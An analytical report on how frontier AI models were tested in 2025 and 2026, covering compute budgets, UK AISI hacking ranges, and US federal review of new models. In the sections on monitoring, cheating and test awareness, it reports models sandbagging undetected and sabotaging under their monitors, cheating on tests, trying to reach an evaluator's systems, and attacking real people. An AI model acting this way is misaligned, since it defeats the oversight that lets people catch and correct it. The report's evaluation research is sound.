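On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 percent, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 with more compute, scored 39.26 percent. The extra compute added about five times as many points as the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Another test covered practical knowledge, the lack of which could hold back someone trying to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80 percent on it when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67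 percent.

Crossing that line did not change OpenAI's safeguards, because the company already classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability. The proxy worked here because the safeguards allowed for more ability than the standard version had shown. If the standard version had scored just below the level at which OpenAI adds safeguards, relying on that score could have left Pro with too little protection. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-5, choosing not to rerun its safety evaluations for the parallel version, although it did measure that version's biological abilities.

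### Should a change in tools or budget require a new test?

Some researchers argue that tests should cover the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and budget. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three sources of improvement: test-time compute, added software, and special assets such as classified data. They argue that a developer cannot anticipate every way others will combine these after release. *The Inference Gap* makes a related criticism of rules that assume training largely determines a model's abilities.

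Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says in *RL for LLMs* (2026) that companies typically run safety tests on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. That is at least 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. UK AISI's example of a rise from 5 to 30 percent covered fewer than five doublings. Nobody can safely extend a trend from five doublings to 17, but a test at the low end gives little evidence of what an attacker with $10 million could do.

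The opposing argument is that the underlying model still limits what the system can do. If testers elicit the model's abilities well and leave a margin for improvement, they should not need to retest it whenever someone adds a tool. Goemans and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that most systems built on frontier models add no important new ability, and that many of the best-known gains from added software depended on models at or near the frontier. Repeated testing also uses scarce staff who could instead build better monitoring of how people use the released product.

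The experiments suggest that not every change invalidates an old result. More compute hardly helped on HealthBench, and removing either of two overlapping tools made no significant difference in the international exercise of July 2025. But the experiments also show that a safety margin is hard to set. In November 2025 METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and allowed for one of 20 hours, a margin of about seven times. A larger budget alone raised UK AISI's estimate for the best models in hacking by about the same factor. The two organisations used different tasks and success rates, and UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software tasks. Still, more computing power could use up a margin that looks generous, even with the same model and tools.

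Automated tests can be fairly cheap to repeat. Attempts in the first UK AISI experiment cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. Newer models may cost more, and staff still have to check the results. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said its quickest tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Expert red-teaming takes longer, and buying more tokens does not reduce that work.

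A short test can show where a full evaluation is needed. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Their full evaluation required 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. The short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a later model would solve. They would be useful for detecting that something had changed, but not for measuring how dangerous the change was.

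Monitoring after release covers tools and uses that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run the model with tools. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring uses 20 percent extra compute. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitoring can therefore miss misaligned behaviour, and it may detect harm only after the harm has begun.

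A developer also cannot monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using test-time compute in a new way. Testers of open-weight models would need to watch for new techniques and repeat their tests when one appears. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers do this for their own models too, by following public leaderboards, research papers and shared code. This monitoring complements retesting by helping to decide when to test again.

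### Changes that call for a new test

A model should be tested again with a larger budget if it was still improving at the old limit and the task could cause serious harm. Testers could extend only the runs on the hardest tasks, continuing until the model stopped solving new ones. UK AISI now plans to do something close to this by defining "minimum informative budgets". But the old tasks may be too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of narrow hacking challenges with only 2.5 million tokens, so repeating that set with more tokens would reveal little.

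Developers should also retest an agent when it gains tools for checking its own work or memory systems that let it continue for much longer. The evidence for retesting after memory changes is less direct, because UK AISI used summaries in its long runs but did not measure their effect separately. Goemans and colleagues add specialised data and equipment to the list, since these may give a government or company abilities that ordinary testers cannot reproduce. The organisation that holds the data or equipment may have to run the test itself or give cleared outsiders access.

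A model with new permissions needs a different test. Access to a user's accounts, as with ChatGPT agent, can expose private information even if the model is no better at hacking than before.

Always-on agents combine several of these changes. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", agents of this kind that run on the same model. Noam Brown points out that the only certain way to learn how an agent behaves after a month is to run it for a month. Few outside testers have had access to a model for that long before release, so a full test of such an agent would probably have to continue after customers begin using it.

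Falling prices can also make an old test misleading, even if the model hasn't changed. Brown suggests that an ability costing $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. A tester who had found a dangerous ability only by spending a lot would then need to reconsider who could afford to use it.

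## The UK institute's cyber tests in 2026: from Claude Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

In 2026 UK AISI tested successive frontier models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for measuring hacking ability. In April the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten runs. In November a newer model broke into a much better protected network in all twelve runs. Because the same institute ran both tests, the results show fairly clearly how long a finding about the best available model stays true.

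### The two networks

A capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one skill. On a range, the model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the intruder starts inside the network and follows a chain of weaknesses that AISI planted.

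The harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the range and its limits in more detail.

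| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 computers in four sub-networks | Smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users |
| Route | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Starting point | Inside the network | More internal access than AISI intended, but no login credentials |
| Defences | No defenders, no defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts | Automated security controls, but nobody watching or responding |
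| Human help | None | None, and no internet access |
| Completion | All 32 steps, ending in control of the network | Compromise of the network by a route the model finds |
| Budget or cost per run | 100 million tokens, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra |

Testers can easily measure partial progress on a planted route by counting the steps a model completes. Zero Energy has no fixed list of steps, so it is harder to tell how close a failed run came to succeeding.

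### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI found that it was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, though it averaged 22 per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was still making progress on The Last Ones when its runs reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

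Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were safe.

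Anthropic did not put the model on general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what worried the company most in its own tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software. The research group Epoch AI puts the initiative at more than $100 million. Because there was no general release, there is no simple answer to whether outsiders tested the model first. AISI reported its results within weeks of the announcement, while access was still restricted.

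The restriction kept such abilities out of general use for about two weeks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to late April. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws.

*AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs and failed Cooling Tower. The model solved one reverse-engineering challenge in just over ten minutes, where human experts had needed hours. It scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks. ypyl ranks that above Mythos Preview, although AISI had given Mythos Preview 73 percent earlier in the month. The scores were too close to show which model was better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack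 tests* reports that AISI saw hacking ability emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, developers need to test each large upgrade for hacking ability even if they never set out to build a hacking model.

Sceptics took the launch of GPT-5.5 as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI summarises their argument: GPT-5.5 was about as capable, and no catastrophe followed its general release. But AISI measures ability with as little interference from safeguards as possible, while the public used GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do without them, since the safeguards may have worked or few capable attackers may have tried.

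### The fix that AISI could not check

AISI also tested those safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests after six hours of expert red-teaming, and OpenAI then changed the protections. AISI could not properly test the final version because of a configuration fault, but OpenAI still released GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak.

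Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) slightly overstated the problem when it objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside red-teamers did attack the final configuration, although OpenAI organised those campaigns and reported the results. Even if a model blocks every jailbreak that testers have already verified, a new one might still work. In the American institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks had worked far better than known ones. AISI was well placed to look for a new attack on GPT-5.5 because it had found the first in less than a working day.

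The fault was ordinary, and a few more days might have been enough to supply a working version and repeat the attack, but OpenAI was not required to wait. AISI does not appear to have published a later check of the same configuration.

### A newer checkpoint under the same name

In mid-May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had kept the model's name, as it did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so a rule that required testing only for newly named models would have missed the improvement.

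With only ten runs per checkpoint, the rise from three successes to six could be chance, because two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45 percent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real change. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as three of ten, one more than in April, which is too small a difference to mean much.

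AISI's forecasts also fell behind. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. A tester who used the first estimate to set a safety margin for the next six months would have allowed for growth of about 1.7 times. Using the second estimate would have raised that to 2.4 times, which was still too low.

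### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results from the harder range on 1 December. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | No general release |
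| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Safeguards, yes; date of the range test unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | No general release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | No general release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Probably not on this range |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Probably not on this range |
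| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Yes |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, Constantin reports, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. The other two dates are less clear. AISI built its harder ranges after the April report and needed five months for Zero Energy, so that range was probably not ready until after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one test acted against real people, and it resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

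A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The two Astra models solved the range equally reliably, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

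AISI was most surprised by how the models got in. They treated the network as an open research problem, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in the company's safety framework. One of OpenAI's criteria for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

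A misconfiguration in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, according to Thesis9. The results therefore cannot show that either Astra model could break into such a network from outside, but they can still be compared with results from The Last Ones, where the attack also starts inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

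Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and this limits the result more than the setup error does. A 15-hour attack gives a security team many chances to notice something. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private testing firm Irregular, found that the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting flaws (100 percent against 85 percent) but about the same on evading detection (52 percent against 51 percent).

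Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet the same model solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Reading only one of these reports would have given the wrong idea of how settled the question was. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". The models in AISI's test also started with a foothold, and GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days before it succeeded, so it could have failed in a shorter test.

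### How long the findings lasted

In April, Mythos Preview was at first the only model that could finish The Last Ones, but GPT-5.5 could too by the end of the month. The finding that no model could complete Cooling Tower held for about a month. Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests.

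Once a model solves a range every time, testers can learn little from that range about the next model, beyond whether it works faster or more cheaply. Other tests have the same problem. OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, when it announced GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9 reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than the earlier range.

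Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to roughly $2,000, while building a new range takes specialists months. AISI could therefore afford to rerun the test on every new checkpoint, but the results would be of limited use until it had a harder one. It plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. Until then, nobody can tell from these tests whether OpenAI's models are better at hacking than, say, Anthropic's newest ones.

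The November test was early enough to inform the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The public record does not show whether AISI's results led to those measures or whether OpenAI had already planned them. The results became public two weeks after the release.

### Open-weight models

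OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither after publishing the weights, and users can often remove the refusal training, so a safety test is useful only before publication.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, that were candidates for the most capable of their kind when they came out. It does not describe early access to either model and ran both through third-party providers, so it almost certainly used the published weights. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

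A full run of The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the cheapest of the three, but it did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, so both may be somewhat more capable than the results suggest.

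AISI and CAISI seem to have tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about a week before anyone could download it. AISI first planned to test the model once its weights were public, which Moonshot had announced for the end of July, but AISI lists a preliminary joint assessment among its posts of 23 July. It is unclear whether Moonshot gave the institutes special access or they used a version it already offered online, so this is not an established case of voluntary testing before release. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

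If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warned against assuming this, because its measurements ended before the large jumps in April, and open-weight developers may not reproduce those jumps on the same schedule. Still, testing the best closed model gives defenders some idea of what they may face within a year from open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or recall.

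### Cheating

In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This doesn't show how often models cheated in each evaluation or how much cheating raised their scores. Cheating can affect results substantially, and had already kept METR from getting a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheating is also hard to define in hacking tests. A model that gets the flag through a fault in the testing software has still exploited a weakness, but not in the system its testers meant it to attack. That ability may be worrying in its own right, but the test was not meant to measure it. In an extreme example, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems during an exercise that the institute had accidentally made impossible.

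Zero Energy avoids part of this problem. It has no planted route, so a model cannot cheat by taking an unexpected one, and AISI had turned off the internet connection. A model could still cheat by attacking the software that ran or scored the simulation. AISI describes the models' hypotheses and home-made tools, which suggests that its staff looked at how the models succeeded as well as whether they did. That takes time when runs last for days. In October AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record.

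### Models that suspect a test

Test environments are easy for AI agents to recognise. In April AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated part of its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in testing before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This may not be directly comparable with AISI's earlier figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which concerned whether the model could tell that it was being tested.

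The 96 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also suspects it is being tested in real use. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence if the model suspects a test mainly when there is one.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested casts less doubt on the Zero Energy successes than on the failures. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time, but a model that suspects a test could hold back. There is no public sign that GPT-5.6 Sol did so, though its failures are still weaker evidence of inability than the Astra models' successes are of ability. Cheating, by contrast, mainly casts doubt on high scores.

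When a model behaves badly in a test, its developer can argue that the model knew nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this defence by recreating, in simulation, the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

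Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Repeating the test would not settle this, because scores would improve under either explanation. Testers would need scenarios that the models cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or records of the models' behavior in customer use.

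## The US government's review of new models, 2024 to 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up what he described as a voluntary review of new models. Later that month the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two new models, and OpenAI limited another to about 20 customers at the administration's request. These actions showed that the US government could delay a model's release, a power that UK AISI lacks, although it can publish what it finds about a model.

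### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes their main promise, that the government would "receive access to major new models from each company" before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 seem to have gone beyond their terms.

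On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, did not mention Meta. The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

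The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers could ask a model about real weapons research or secret hacking methods instead of the harmless stand-ins that British testers had used. NIST did not describe any classified test, so outsiders do not know how CAISI uses this option.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that had not yet been released. NIST did not break down the total, which may also include tests done after release, so the number that repeated an earlier test on a changed model is unknown.

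Nothing published about the agreements defines a "major new model" or lists changes that require another test. In 2024 the institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though Anthropic had kept the old name, so the parties seem to have interpreted the phrase broadly. Access after release has also proved useful, since CAISI found the two security flaws in ChatGPT agent by testing the product customers were already using. But CAISI and the developers apparently decide case by case when to retest a model.

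### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security share this work and consult other officials, including the head of NIST. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.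 The order does not name CAISI.

Under the framework, a developer can take three steps:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

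Press accounts often misdescribe the second step. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a review of up to 30 days before public release. The difference matters for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the review might never have happened. Under the order's wording, a participating developer would give the government access before any of those organisations. The public might then wait much longer than 30 days, because the organisations' early access would fall between the government's access and public release.

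The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single week and still comply. Thirty days is somewhat longer than METR had with GPT-5.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause covers only that section, so it does not affect any powers the government has under other laws, including export laws.

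| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Those that bear on national security, including hacking, biology and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Models included | "Major new models", in the 2024 wording | Models the NSA director designates as covered |
| Access before release | Yes, with no published minimum or maximum | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
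| Access after release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Can a developer decline? | Yes | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary review could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

The order also has no rule for testing a model again. It deals with models under development, and the government's access ends when the developer releases the model to partners. It therefore doesn't cover a released model that gains a terminal, a longer memory or a larger computing budget. Because a larger computing budget alone improved hacking results so much in UK AISI's experiments, a model could fall below the threshold when tested with a small budget and exceed it a few months later with the same weights.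 The agencies must "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, which implies that they will update it, but not that they will rerun it on older models.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing two models it had just unveiled, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. According to Fortune (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. An AI company cannot easily check each user's nationality, so the ban in effect covered everyone, and Anthropic disabled the models for all users late on Friday 12 June.

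Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two, probably because the government had approved the users of Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Officials lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access on 1 July.

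Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made. At that point, outsiders could not tell whether the restored model differed from the one Anthropic had withdrawn, or whether anyone had tested any changes.

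Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the ban had a factual basis. Allies of the president blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and essentially said he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought this was partly true. UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview that spring partly support him, but they provide little evidence of what customers could have done with Fable 5, which was a later model and had its safeguards on.

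### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. It objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", saying it would keep the best tools from users and developers.

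Press reports describe more government control than OpenAI did. The Associated Press wrote that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use Sol. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's wording could mean that it only told officials who the customers were, or that it waited for officials to accept them, which is much more restrictive.

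According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Sol's abilities in biology and coding attracted attention as well as its hacking skills, so the review covered more than the order's benchmark, which deals only with hacking. The review also came before the framework existed, as the agencies had until 1 August to finish it. OpenAI made Sol generally available in July.

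In the earlier cases, from GPT-4 to ChatGPT agent, there was no public sign that an outside test had delayed a launch. The delay in GPT-5.6's general release coincided with a government review, but CAISI's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test results affected the length of the delay. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that Sol did not cross its internal risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools.

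The Next Web reported that OpenAI was already planning such a combination, an "ultra" mode that would split a task among several sub-agents. A test of Sol working alone might underestimate what it could do in that mode, and the public record does not show which version CAISI examined. If the government tested only the version in the preview, it had a good reason to test again when the new mode arrived.

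### How voluntary the review was

The review was formally voluntary, and the June order did not require OpenAI to show the government GPT-5.6 or to limit its customers. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced its chief rival to withdraw its best models, and could reasonably expect trouble if it refused. The pressure is an inference from the timing, since there is no evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company described the preview as part of its regular dealings with the government.

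Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint applies to both June cases, though one involved a legal order and the other a request. The companies had no published standard in either case for which test result would allow a general release.

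In the administration's defence, models' hacking ability had grown faster than forecasters expected that spring, and Congress had passed no law on testing models before release. A request is quick, and officials can drop it when the danger has passed. It also let OpenAI's partners start using the model during the review. Still, a published requirement could have been easier on developers than a request, because they would have known in advance what the government wanted and could have challenged a decision in court. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

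### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had also not disclosed how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government was inviting the companies to take part in tests of offensive hacking ability.

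Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model were classified. The White House didn't publish the framework itself either, although it was unclassified.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that by early September federal agencies were defending a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. The allegation was that officials could use the framework to hide corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. No public evidence supports this, but the secrecy also makes it hard to disprove. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, criticised the framework.

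More than 25 organisations from the left and the right also wrote to the White House, asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had shown the framework to selected technology companies in August and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The signatories argued that this favoured the biggest companies, which could prepare for a review whose terms their competitors had not seen. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

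There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If its tasks became public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores less reliable. UK AISI keeps many of its hacking challenges private for similar reasons. Some tasks may also contain methods that the government's own hackers use, or flaws in real software. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid review could aim to score just below it.

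None of this explains why the White House withheld the procedures. It could publish how to request a review, how long a review takes, who may become a trusted partner and whether a changed model must be reviewed again, without revealing any test questions. Repeat review matters most for judging whether test results stay valid, but only the government and the companies it briefed know whether the framework covers it.

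The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the order makes three departments jointly responsible for the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision on each model, and no outsider reviews that decision. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get early access to some of the most capable models.

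The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, and the review lasts at most 30 days. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

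### The dispute over British access

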